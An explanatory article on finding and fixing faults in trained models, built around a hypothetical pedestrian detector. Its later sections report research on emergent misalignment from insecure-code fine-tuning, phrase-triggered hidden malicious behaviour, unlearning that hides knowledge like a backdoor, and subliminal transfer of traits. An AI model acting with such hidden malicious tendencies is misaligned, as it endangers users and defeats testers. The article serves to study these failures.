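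Bloomfield and Rushby take a harsher tone in the 2025 paper, calling the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem" and urging engineers to stop trying. Yet they also call internal tuning of models "welcome and necessary", and their reasons support only the milder position. They give good grounds for thinking that present methods can't provide strong assurance for a large network, but they don't show that no method ever will.

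### When the guard needs machine learning too

The drone's guard needs only a position, which conventional instruments supply, but a car's guard needs information about what is on the road, which engineers have no good way to get in detail without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, which is why they say both perspectives are necessary.

Suppose a conventional program checks each planned maneuver for safety. If it relies on the detector's output, it will approve a maneuver that hits a person the detector missed. The program therefore needs its own means of perception. If this also uses machine learning, engineers have to ask what will guard against its errors.

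Engineers can give the guard a simpler task. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests automatic emergency braking with a simple sensor such as radar, which they could assure for narrow conditions such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The braking system doesn't need to tell a pedestrian from a lamppost. But it may brake unnecessarily or too hard, or cause a rear-end collision, and it doesn't prevent many other kinds of accident.

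A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why a simple check can be useful. An Uber self-driving car hit a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked only for a solid object would not have needed the right label, although it would still have had to predict where she was going.

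Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put a second learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. The main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The second system, which models the road in less detail, would detect an unidentified obstruction and change lanes early, so the brake would not be needed. Nobody has to prove that the second system makes the car safe, because its purpose is only to make emergency stops rare enough for people to tolerate. It can do that if it doesn't fail on the same objects as the main system.

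In Bloomfield and Rushby's most elaborate design, the car has several emergency guards for different driving conditions, and another component recognizes the conditions and selects the right guard. They allow that this selector might use machine learning "of credible trustworthiness". So even their preferred design for a car may trust a learned component to some extent, although for a much easier task than recognizing pedestrians.

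### Diagnosing the pedestrian detector

An engineer who holds this view would start from the hazard, a car hitting a person, and ask what would keep a missed detection from causing a collision. If nothing would, the fault is in the car's design, which makes braking depend on one unassured component. The search for causes ends at the design because that is the part the carmaker can change.

Suppose it adds a radar brake that responds to any solid object, and the brake fails to stop the car in time for 5% of the people the detector misses.

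| Encounters | Number | Detector misses | Brake also fails | Share in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users at dusk | 200 | 80 | 4 | 2% |
| All others | 9,800 | 20 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.05% |

The car is now twenty times safer, without anyone having to find out why the detector misses wheelchair users. But wheelchair users are still nearly two hundred times as likely as other people to be in danger, because a brake that works equally well for everyone reduces every group's risk by the same factor. The car also makes an emergency stop for 76 of the 200 wheelchair users, or 38%, compared with 19 of the other 9,800 people.

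To narrow that difference, the carmaker needs either a brake that works especially well for wheelchair users or a detector that misses fewer of them. It has to go back to the supplier for a better detector, and the supplier will need to know why the current one misses wheelchair users. If the carmaker sets only an overall target when it orders the brake, it will repeat the mistake it made with the detector.

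## Can a fault in a trained model be located and removed?

To improve the detector, the supplier has to find out why it misses wheelchair users at dusk and fix the cause. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, this takes verification, diagnosis and correction, followed by a second verification, called *nonregression verification*, to check that the correction broke nothing.

For the leap-year bug, all of this might take a morning, but each step is harder for the detector.

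### Finding something to diagnose

Verification requires a condition that the detector can violate. A single miss is not enough, because a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a fault, as Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) point out in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*. The overall limit of 1% does not help either, since the detector meets it. Suppose, then, that the carmaker also requires the detector to miss at most 10% of wheelchair users at dusk. The detector misses 40% of them, so it violates this condition.

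Someone still had to think of testing wheelchair users at dusk. Programmers often judge a set of tests by the share of the code it runs. Researchers have proposed a similar measure for networks, *neuron coverage*, which is based on how many of a network's internal units the test inputs activate. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) drew random sets of test images and counted the different kinds of failure each set exposed. Neither neuron coverage nor its more elaborate variants were consistently related to that count. Sets with more varied images did expose more kinds of failure, but the rank correlation was only about 0.25 to 0.4 in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. Collecting varied images therefore improves a supplier's chance of including wheelchair users at dusk but does not guarantee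 it.

Developers can sometimes trace a failed test to a line of code. Morovati and colleagues reproduce a script from Stack Overflow whose developer knew only that it performed badly. The script sorted text into several categories, but one line set a loss function meant for yes-or-no questions, and the next set an unsuitable measure of accuracy. The researchers' tool, FL4Deep, collects information about a script, its data and its software environment, and ranks the likely faults. On 100 faulty scripts, it identified mismatched software libraries with 100% accuracy, data problems with 84% and wrong loss functions with 69%. Because it relies on rules about commonly known faults, it can't help much when the script is sound but the model still performs badly on some people.

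### Grouping the failures

A tester can look for patterns among a network's failures without examining its internals. Aghababaeyan and colleagues count each group of similar failures as one fault, because a developer learns little more from fifty failures with the same cause than from one.

They begin with every image the model mislabels in the training and test sets. A different network, VGG-16, turns each image into 512 numbers that describe features such as shapes and colors. The researchers add two more numbers, one for the correct label and one for the model's label. An algorithm called UMAP compresses these 514 numbers into a shorter list, and another, HDBSCAN, groups densely packed images into clusters and treats the rest as noise. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the method found 85 to 187 clusters per model.

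To test whether a model fails on the images in a cluster for the same reason, the researchers used the ten largest clusters for each of two models. For each cluster, they retrained the model on its original training set plus 85% of the cluster's images, and tested it on the other 15%. They did this five times, with a new random split each time. The original models had got all the test images wrong, and the table gives the share that the retrained models got right.

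| Model | Held-out images from the same cluster | Images from other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The gap between the columns is good evidence that a cluster groups failures that the same remedy can fix. The right-hand column is harder to interpret. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that correcting one fault may partly correct related ones. But some of these images would probably have come out right after any retraining, because the researchers had picked images that the first training run got wrong, and two runs rarely get exactly the same images wrong. They report no control in which they retrained on the original data alone, so it is unclear how much of the 28% or 30% is due to the added images. The validation also covers only images that used to fail, so it does not measure how many previously correct images the retrained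 model gets wrong.

For the pedestrian detector, the 80 misses at dusk would probably form one or two clusters, while the boy with the kite and the woman by the hedge would be noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deleted the noise from their experiments, which removed 56 of the 12-layer network's 1,707 failures on test images. They reasoned that an image outside every cluster can't be associated with a fault as they define it, which would mean that no fault causes the detector to miss the boy with the kite.

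The clusters also contain very little information about the model. Of the 514 numbers for each image, only the predicted label comes from the model under test. The rest come from VGG-16 and the person who labeled the image. The number of clusters also depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, which the researchers chose partly by statistical scores and partly by looking at the results. A cluster is a useful description of a group of failures, but it doesn't correspond to a location in the network.

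Later work treats the clusters as the faults themselves. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, start from the problem that labeling test images is expensive, so a tester may be able to afford only 1% of them. Their method ranks unlabeled images by how likely the model is to get them wrong. It uses the model's own uncertainty, the labels of similar training images, and the things that appear in the picture. For each such concept, it computes

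failure ratio = (training images with the concept that the model gets wrong) / (all training images with the concept).

If the detector does badly on its few training images of wheelchairs, "wheelchair" gets a high ratio, and new images of wheelchairs move up the list.

The largest test used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a model whose failures formed 5,801 clusters. A tester who labelled 500 images could expose at most 500 of these clusters. The 500 images that CAFD ranked highest exposed about 405, compared with about 380 for the best of five rival methods. This saves testers labelling work, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues rely on the 2021 method for the claim that each of the 5,801 clusters has its own cause, and that method's retraining test covered twenty clusters in two much smaller models.

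### Searching the neurons

A *neuron* is a unit in a layer of a network that produces one of the layer's activations. If a few neurons caused the misses at dusk, the fault would have a location, much as the leap-year bug does.

The main obstacle was that individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so altering it to correct a mistake about cats might have impaired the model's recognition of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for everything it has learned packs several unrelated concepts into each one. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the activations as a larger set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They hoped that each feature would have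 a single meaning.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They compared the models' features before and after fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to ill-intentioned characters. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behavior most strongly. Increasing it made a model more malicious, and decreasing it made a malicious model less so. Its activity also helped predict whether a model would misbehave.

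This comes close to locating a fault, because the researchers found a feature inside the model and changing it changed the failures. But they could compare each model with a well-behaved earlier version, and the pedestrian detector has no such version. The feature is also a direction in the model's activations, to which many neurons contribute, so there is no single neuron to repair.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argued that researchers could mostly do without the second network. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the insides of models. In preliminary audits of one open language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started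 at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and says that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the early examples of superposition.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. The weak activations could matter a good deal for repairs. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An engineer who switched it off to correct a mistake about the *Titanic* might affect how the model writes about ships in general, though the engineer could at least guess this side effect in advance.

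Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace *circuits*, the chains of units that lead to an output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main groups of neurons of one language model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So for any given word, an engineer could ignore most of these neurons and still account for nearly all of the model's performance.

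The number of neurons that remain can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The two results are compatible because each neuron can be easy to read even when hundreds of thousands contribute to a single token, but finding a fault among that many would still take a long time.

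In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. However, the same neuron can serve unrelated facts at different times. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

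Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. This should help with diagnosis, since an engineer can read what each neuron contributes. Correction may be harder, because if a right answer depends on many neurons, a wrong one probably does too, and each of those neurons is also used in other computations.

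A search can also report a location for a fault where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that many methods for explaining networks, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of a network whose weights are random. An engineer who finds a "wheelchair neuron" in the detector should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy. If the search finds a wheelchair neuron there too, the first one is weak evidence of where the fault lies. A stronger test is to alter the neuron and see whether the misses change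 on new images, much as the OpenAI researchers altered the toxic persona feature to test its effect.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

*Training-data attribution* looks for the cause outside the network, among the examples that shaped it. Suppose the detector gives a woman in a wheelchair a score of 0.3, and the supplier wants to know how much one training image, z, had to do with it. Ideally,

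effect of z = (her score after training on all images) − (her score after training on all images except z).

With 60,000 training images, this would take 60,000 extra training runs. A cheaper estimate follows from the way training works. Whenever the training program uses z, it moves the weights by −η times the slope of the penalty on z. That step changes the woman's score by approximately

−η × (slope of her score) · (slope of the penalty on z),

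where the dot means multiplying the two slopes weight by weight and adding up the results. The sum over all the steps that used z estimates how far z raised or lowered her score.

Suppose the images with the most negative totals show shopping carts at dusk, correctly labeled as containing no pedestrian. The supplier would have a good lead, since the network may be treating wheelchairs as carts. But estimates of this kind have often agreed poorly with the results of retraining without the examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reported near-optimal predictions from a method that calculates how the whole training run depends on each example.

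Even a perfect estimate would not isolate a fault, because every score depends slightly on thousands of images, and the shopping carts were correctly labeled. The method can also rank only images in the training set, but the detector's problem is more likely to come from images missing from it.

The training examples responsible for a failure can be about different facts from the ones the model fails to retrieve. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, observed that a language model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" correctly but fail after "The capital of X:". They trained two models in two stages. In the first stage, one model saw each fact in five forms, and the other saw the same facts only as statements. In the second, both received identical training on new facts, all as statements. Afterward both completed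 statements about the new facts almost equally well, but their performance differed sharply when the request took another form.

When the second model fails on one of the new facts, the cause lies in the first stage, which dealt with other facts, because both models learned the new fact from exactly the same examples. An engineer who searched the training data for the name of the country would therefore miss the cause. This may be part of the reason Anthropic found no single root cause when it searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning.

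### Four kinds of correction

Engineers who have some diagnosis can correct a model in several ways.

| Correction | What engineers change | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The data, code or settings | Training produces a new set |
| Fine-tuning | The data for some additional training | Many of them shift from their current values |
| Editing | Selected weights, directly | Only the selected ones change |
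| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | Nothing |

In experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, retraining enabled a model to handle correctly about two thirds of the held-out images from a group on which it had always failed. This is a large improvement, but the model still got about one in three wrong, even though the retraining targeted that group.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute and can be very effective. The OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior in a model that had been behaving maliciously. So few examples probably changed which of its existing behaviors the model displayed, rather than teaching it good behavior from scratch.

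A behavior that no longer appears may still be in the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effect carried over to new material seemed to work like a *backdoor*, a behavior that stays hidden until certain inputs trigger it. In another case study, they found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

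In the 2004 vocabulary, such a model still contains the fault, which has become dormant for the inputs that testers are likely to try. Similarly, a workaround hid the compiler bug from Anthropic's engineers for months. A supplier who fine-tunes the detector on the 80 missed images and tests it on the same 80 would learn very little. Even new images from the same crossing might not reveal that the misses continue elsewhere.

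Editing seems closest to patching a line of code, and it is easiest to understand in a network whose contents engineers know exactly. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, calculate the weights of a fact-storing layer by formula, without any training. The layer works inside a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and engineers can edit its facts without retraining. The simplest memory of this general kind shows both why editing works and how it can go wrong. Represent each question by a list of numbers k of length 1, and each answer by a list v, and store all the pairs in one grid of weights:

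M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … ,

where v₁k₁ᵀ is the grid that results from multiplying every number in v₁ by every number in k₁. To ask question 2, one multiplies M by k₂, and if the questions don't overlap, the result is exactly v₂. To replace that answer with a new one, v*, an engineer adds (v* − v₂)k₂ᵀ to the grid. The reply to question 1 then changes by

(k₁ · k₂) × (v* − v₂),

where k₁ · k₂ measures the overlap between the two questions. If the overlap is zero, the edit has no side effect. If it is 0.2, a fifth of the change leaks into the answer to question 1.

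The engineer can calculate these side effects in advance only because every pair stored in the grid is known. Nobody has a complete list of what a trained model's weights store or how much the stored items overlap. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts depend on many neurons suggests that an edit would often have to be spread across many neurons too, which gives it more ways to alter other stored items.

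Steering avoids changing the weights. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, steering open models through individual neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Jang and colleagues used a related technique to change a model's internal state just before it gives an answer. This could make the model retrieve a fact it had failed to retrieve, or stop it from retrieving one it otherwise could. The same change worked across different facts, and even across different relations, such as capitals and currencies.

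Avižienis and colleagues allow for this kind of repair in systems already in use, where engineers may first isolate a fault with a workaround or a patch and remove it later. The workaround affects other inputs too. If the supplier steers it toward higher scores at dusk, the detector will find more wheelchair users, but the car will probably also brake for more lampposts, as it would if the supplier lowered the threshold.

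### When a correction breaks something else

Suppose the supplier retrains the detector with more images of wheelchair users at dusk and runs the 10,000 test images again.

| Test images | Number | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users at dusk | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| All others | 9,800 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 70 |

The new detector meets both conditions. It misses 10% of wheelchair users at dusk and 0.7% of pedestrians overall. Yet it misses at least 30 people whom the old detector found, because misses among other pedestrians rose from 20 to 50. The number could be as high as 70 if the new detector finds everyone the old one missed. The totals don't show the exact number, so the supplier has to compare the two detectors image by image.

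Whether the roads have become safer depends on the operational profile. Retraining has lowered the miss rate for wheelchair users at dusk by 30 percentage points and raised it for everyone else by about 0.31 points. If wheelchair users at dusk make up a share p of all encounters, the total number of misses falls only if

0.30 × p > 0.0031 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be more than about 1%. In the test, p is 2%. In a town where it is 0.2%, the new detector would miss nearly twice as many people in all as the old one did. A carmaker might reasonably accept this for the sake of a fairer detector, but it should know that it is making that choice.

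The supplier also can't assume that the new images caused the 30 extra misses. If it retrained several times on the old data with different starting weights, the misses among other pedestrians might range from 10 to 55. It needs those runs as a control, for the same reason that Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. Whatever the cause, the new detector misses pedestrians whom the old one would have found, but the supplier needs to know the cause to decide what to try next.

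Patches to ordinary programs can also break things, as in Shaw's example from semiconductor manufacturing. But when the bank's programmer corrects the length of February, she can work out from the code which loans the change affects (those that run across a February 29) and show that the calculation for all the others is unchanged. If the patch causes a problem elsewhere, she can fix it separately and keep the first correction.

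The supplier has no such assurance about any image. Retraining has replaced all the weights, so every score may have changed at least slightly, and the test covers only 10,000 of the vast number of images that the detector will process. The supplier also cannot keep the improvement at dusk while undoing the new misses. It can add images like those of the 50 people and train again, but this will produce a third detector with its own misses. The bank uses nonregression verification to check a correction, whereas the supplier has to evaluate what is in effect a new product.

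### A thing in the weights or a description of behavior

In one sense the detector's fault is in its weights, since changing only the weights changes which people it misses. But that is no more informative than saying that the leap-year bug is somewhere in the bank's program. Engineers want to know whether a small part of the weights accounts for the misses, so that they can change only that part.

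A fault can have a location even if there is more than one way to correct it. A programmer could fix the leap-year bug in several ways, but the bug is still in the date routine, because the programmer can change a few lines there and say in advance what else will change. Two good detectors could likewise differ in every weight, and neither would be a standard for the other. A weight may therefore have no correct value, but that doesn't show that it can't be faulty.

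The toxic persona feature partly meets that standard. Researchers can turn it up or down with predictable effects on malicious behavior, and it has similar effects in models with different fine-tuning. The internal state that Jang and colleagues altered is another good candidate, because the same change worked for facts the researchers had not used to find it. In both cases engineers can change something inside the model, but neither result establishes that everything else stays the same.

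All that is known about the missed wheelchair users at dusk is a pattern of misses and a remedy that reduces it. The same is true of the clusters found by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. The recent work on neurons makes it more plausible that someone will trace such a pattern to particular units, and the detector is far smaller than the language models in those studies. But there is much less evidence that a neuron can be changed without disturbing anything else than that it can be interpreted. No method has given a reason to think that the 20 scattered misses share a location.

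The supplier would therefore do better to record the fault as "misses wheelchair users at dusk", with the images that show it, than as a list of suspect neurons. The next retraining may change what the neurons compute, but the description and images will still be usable.

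## Can faults be prevented by controlling the training data?

A supplier that has recorded "misses wheelchair users at dusk" can find out why such images were scarce and change how it collects them before it trains its next detector. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same practice for designed systems, where developers record the faults in their products and change the development process to eliminate the causes. They also mention design methods. With *information hiding*, each module of a program keeps its details private so that other modules can't depend on them. In a *strongly typed* language, programmers state what kind of value each variable holds, and the compiler rejects a program that tries to multiply a name by a date.

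Nobody writes the weights of a network, so developers can apply these methods only to what goes into training.

| Prevention in designed software | Nearest counterpart in training | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Process improvement from recorded faults | Requirements on the data | Collect at least 1,200 images of wheelchair users at dusk |
| Type checking | Checks on labels and formats | Reject an image that has no label |
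| Information hiding | Filtering | Crop out the time stamp so that the detector can't rely on it |

The match between filtering and information hiding is the weakest. Information hiding also helps keep a mistake in one module from affecting the others, but in training any example can change any weight.

Developers of learned models also choose a loss or a reward, which has no counterpart in the table. The supplier could make each of its 60 images of wheelchair users at dusk count twenty times in the loss, which would raise their share of the total weight from 0.1% to about 2%. But the images would still show the same 60 scenes, and the detector might learn to recognize those scenes rather than wheelchairs. Leaving out a reward can also prevent a fault. OpenAI could have left users' thumbs-up ratings out of its GPT-4o update, but they had looked beneficial when the company tested them alone.

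### Requirements and label checks

Adelard advises that training data should contain the kinds of thing the task involves, in proportion to how common they are. For the detector, this again means about 1,200 images of wheelchair users at dusk. But as Salay and colleagues noted, even a representative collection has few examples of rare cases. With 20 kinds of pedestrian, 5 levels of light, 6 kinds of weather and 10 kinds of street, there are 6,000 combinations, so 60,000 images average ten for each. Someone has to decide which combinations need more, and a carmaker that had thought of wheelchair users at dusk could have ordered images of them from the start. Data requirements are therefore good at preventing a fault from recurring, but less good at preventing it the first time.

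Wrong and missing labels are easier to define, and they are common. *D-semble* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2025) collects published estimates of the share of faulty data in well-known datasets: 5.83% for ImageNet, 20% for a large set of chest X-rays, and 33% and 70% for two sets of images for self-driving cars.

Developers can look for labelling faults by training a model on the data and flagging labels that contradict its confident predictions. This works badly where the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. If annotators overlooked most wheelchair users at dusk, a detector trained on their labels will overlook them too, and the check will not flag the missing labels. *Datactive* (2024) proposes a method that finds missing and misplaced annotations without using a detector's predictions, which may avoid this problem.

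### Experiments with known faults

Researchers can measure how much bad data matters by deliberately damaging a carefully checked dataset. A dependability group at the University of British Columbia did this in *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2022). The group used three image datasets, which contained everyday objects, traffic signs, and chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. They mislabeled, removed or repeated a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the training images, then trained seven kinds of network on the results.

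One network diagnosed pneumonia with 90% accuracy after training on the original X-rays. After the researchers changed 10% of the labels, its accuracy was 55%, barely better than chance. The X-ray set had only 5,239 training images, and the traffic-sign models generally lost less accuracy.

The group also tested five ways of training an accurate model despite wrong labels. The table shows the results for the same network with the same 10% of labels wrong. The last column gives the share of test images that the network got wrong after faulty training, out of those it had got right after clean training. Without any countermeasure, accuracy fell from 90% to 55%, so this share was at least 35/90, or 39%.

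| Technique | How it works | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | | At least 39% |
| Label correction | A second network, trained on verified labels, corrects the rest | 29% |
| Robust loss | A different loss formula reduces the influence of wrong labels | 15% |
| Knowledge distillation | The network trains partly on the outputs of an earlier copy of itself | 13% |
| Label smoothing | Each label counts as probable rather than certain | 5% |
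| Ensemble | Five different networks vote | 5% |

These techniques are fault tolerance for the development process, since the wrong labels stay in the data, but fault prevention for the finished model. The best technique depends on how many labels are wrong, which developers rarely know. Label correction did worst here, yet it did best on the X-rays when half the labels were wrong. Ensembles did well in most settings, but they take five times as much computing to run.

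Removing images did much less harm than mislabeling them. Most models could still learn to recognize traffic signs after the researchers had deleted half of the training images. But the researchers deleted images at random, so they did not test the pedestrian detector supplier's problem, which was data that lacked one kind of scene and had plenty of everything else. If a collection has 1,200 images of wheelchair users at dusk, randomly deleting half of the collection leaves about 600 of them. Getting down to the supplier's 60 would require deleting about 95% of the collection.

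Wrong labels are also spread unevenly. Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated which labels people confuse in five datasets. They measured how concentrated these confusions were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every possible confusion is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all of them. It was 0.6 for everyday objects, where annotators often confused cats with dogs, and 0.95 for traffic signs. Only the X-rays, with two possible labels, had a low value (0.2). The researchers then injected faults that followed these patterns and used a search program to find combinations of three networks that withstood them. These ensembles were on average 32% more resilient than the best single network.

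The group's study of object detection is closest to the pedestrian detector. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names it. In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023) first put one fault into each of 10% of the images in a traffic dataset. This had no measurable effect, because the images contained so many objects that only 1.4% of the annotations were wrong. They then damaged 10% of all annotations by shrinking and moving the boxes, leaving the names correct. One detector's usual accuracy score fell only from 0.44 to 0.43, but a second score, which penalizes confusion between very different things, such as a traffic light and a vehicle, fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Performance seemed to fall most on small objects, including people and stop signs. The researchers designed the second score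 and chose its penalties, so the size of the fall partly reflects their choices, but damaging only the boxes still made the detector worse at identifying objects.

### One label among many

A single wrong label usually has no detectable effect. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) imagine a developer whose classifier mistakes a car for an animal because a script labeled all five cars in the training data as animals. She tries to trace the mistake backward, as she would in a program, but the output depends on every weight and every weight depends on every training example. She then corrects one label at a time and retrains, but the classifier still makes the same mistake.

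Chakarov and colleagues compare this to an election that one side wins by 56 votes to 45. Every vote for the winner contributed, but changing any one of them would not have changed the result. They therefore score each label by estimating how often it would decide the outcome across many alternative labelings of the data. In tests on deliberately damaged data, changing the labels with the highest scores improved the classifier, but changing those with scores below 0.28 made it worse.

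Prevention therefore means limiting the number of mistakes in the training data. A programmer can identify the missing leap-year rule as the cause of the wrong interest payment, but an annotator who mislabels one wheelchair user probably hasn't caused any particular miss. A supplier has to decide how many such mistakes it can tolerate.

### Filtering what a language model reads

Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to check. Training a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge tends only to hide it, and anyone who can download the weights can bring it back with a little more training.

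In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the data before training to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with questions about related but fairly harmless facts. A program first searched every document for blocklisted terms and passed those with fewer than two, more than 90% of the collection. A small language model then classified each remaining document by whether it was actually about the unwanted subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training required.

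The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the main collection. When judging possible answers one at a time, this model did no better than chance on the dangerous subject. Its scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. It still resisted the researchers' attempts to teach it the missing material after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had stopped working within a few hundred steps at most.

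This is the best evidence that controlling the training data can prevent something in a model, but the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to do harm, and the models were small. The filtered models could still use the unwanted facts when given a text containing them. Adding a safeguard after training helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

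O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for *propensities*, meaning a model's behavioral tendencies rather than its knowledge. Two other groups had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove a precise fact because it comes from a small set of documents, while a model can become rude or compliant without training on any particular document. This fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it by filtering for knowledge and for a propensity in otherwise identical models.

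One of their failed experiments shows how poorly intuition predicts the effect of training data. They added documents full of deliberately false biology, expecting the model to learn the wrong answers. Further training on these documents often raised its score on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well on their tests.

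### When narrow data changes unrelated behavior

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The group's later paper in *Nature* (January 2026) reported rates as high as 50%.

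The control experiments make this important for prevention. A model fine-tuned on secure code remained well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not in itself the cause. Another model also remained well behaved after fine-tuning on the same insecure code, but in its training data the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. A checker that examined only the code would have found the same vulnerabilities in the harmful and harmless datasets. In a further version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its malicious answers also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

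The "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI's researchers found inside such models describes what changes, but not why training changes so much. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. To train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, they had to add a penalty for changing its behavior elsewhere. Without the penalty, training favored a general change, which fitted the examples better for the same amount of change in the weights. On this account, training made the model harmful in general because that was an easier way to reproduce the examples than making it harmful in one subject.

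The security-class control suggests a countermeasure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, and left the instruction out when they used the model. The model then showed much less of that behavior. This prevents a fault without removing or correcting any answers in the data, but developers have to know which trait to name in the instruction.

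### When harmless data carries a trait

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where inspecting the training data would not help. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't purely numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The original model named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time, while the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

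The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers took a model that had become malicious through training on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, and a short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Suppose that both models start from weights w, and that the trait moves the first model to w + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. For any input x, their outputs then differ by about ε(s · d), where s is the slope of the output at x. If the second model trains to reduce the square of this difference, its weights move by an amount proportional to ε(s · d)s. The part of that movement in the direction d is proportional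 to

ε(s · d)²,

which can never be negative. Whatever x is about, imitation pulls the second model toward the first, if it moves it along d at all. If the second model started somewhere else, its slopes would be different and the argument would fail. The calculation covers small steps, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, so it makes the result less surprising without predicting its size.

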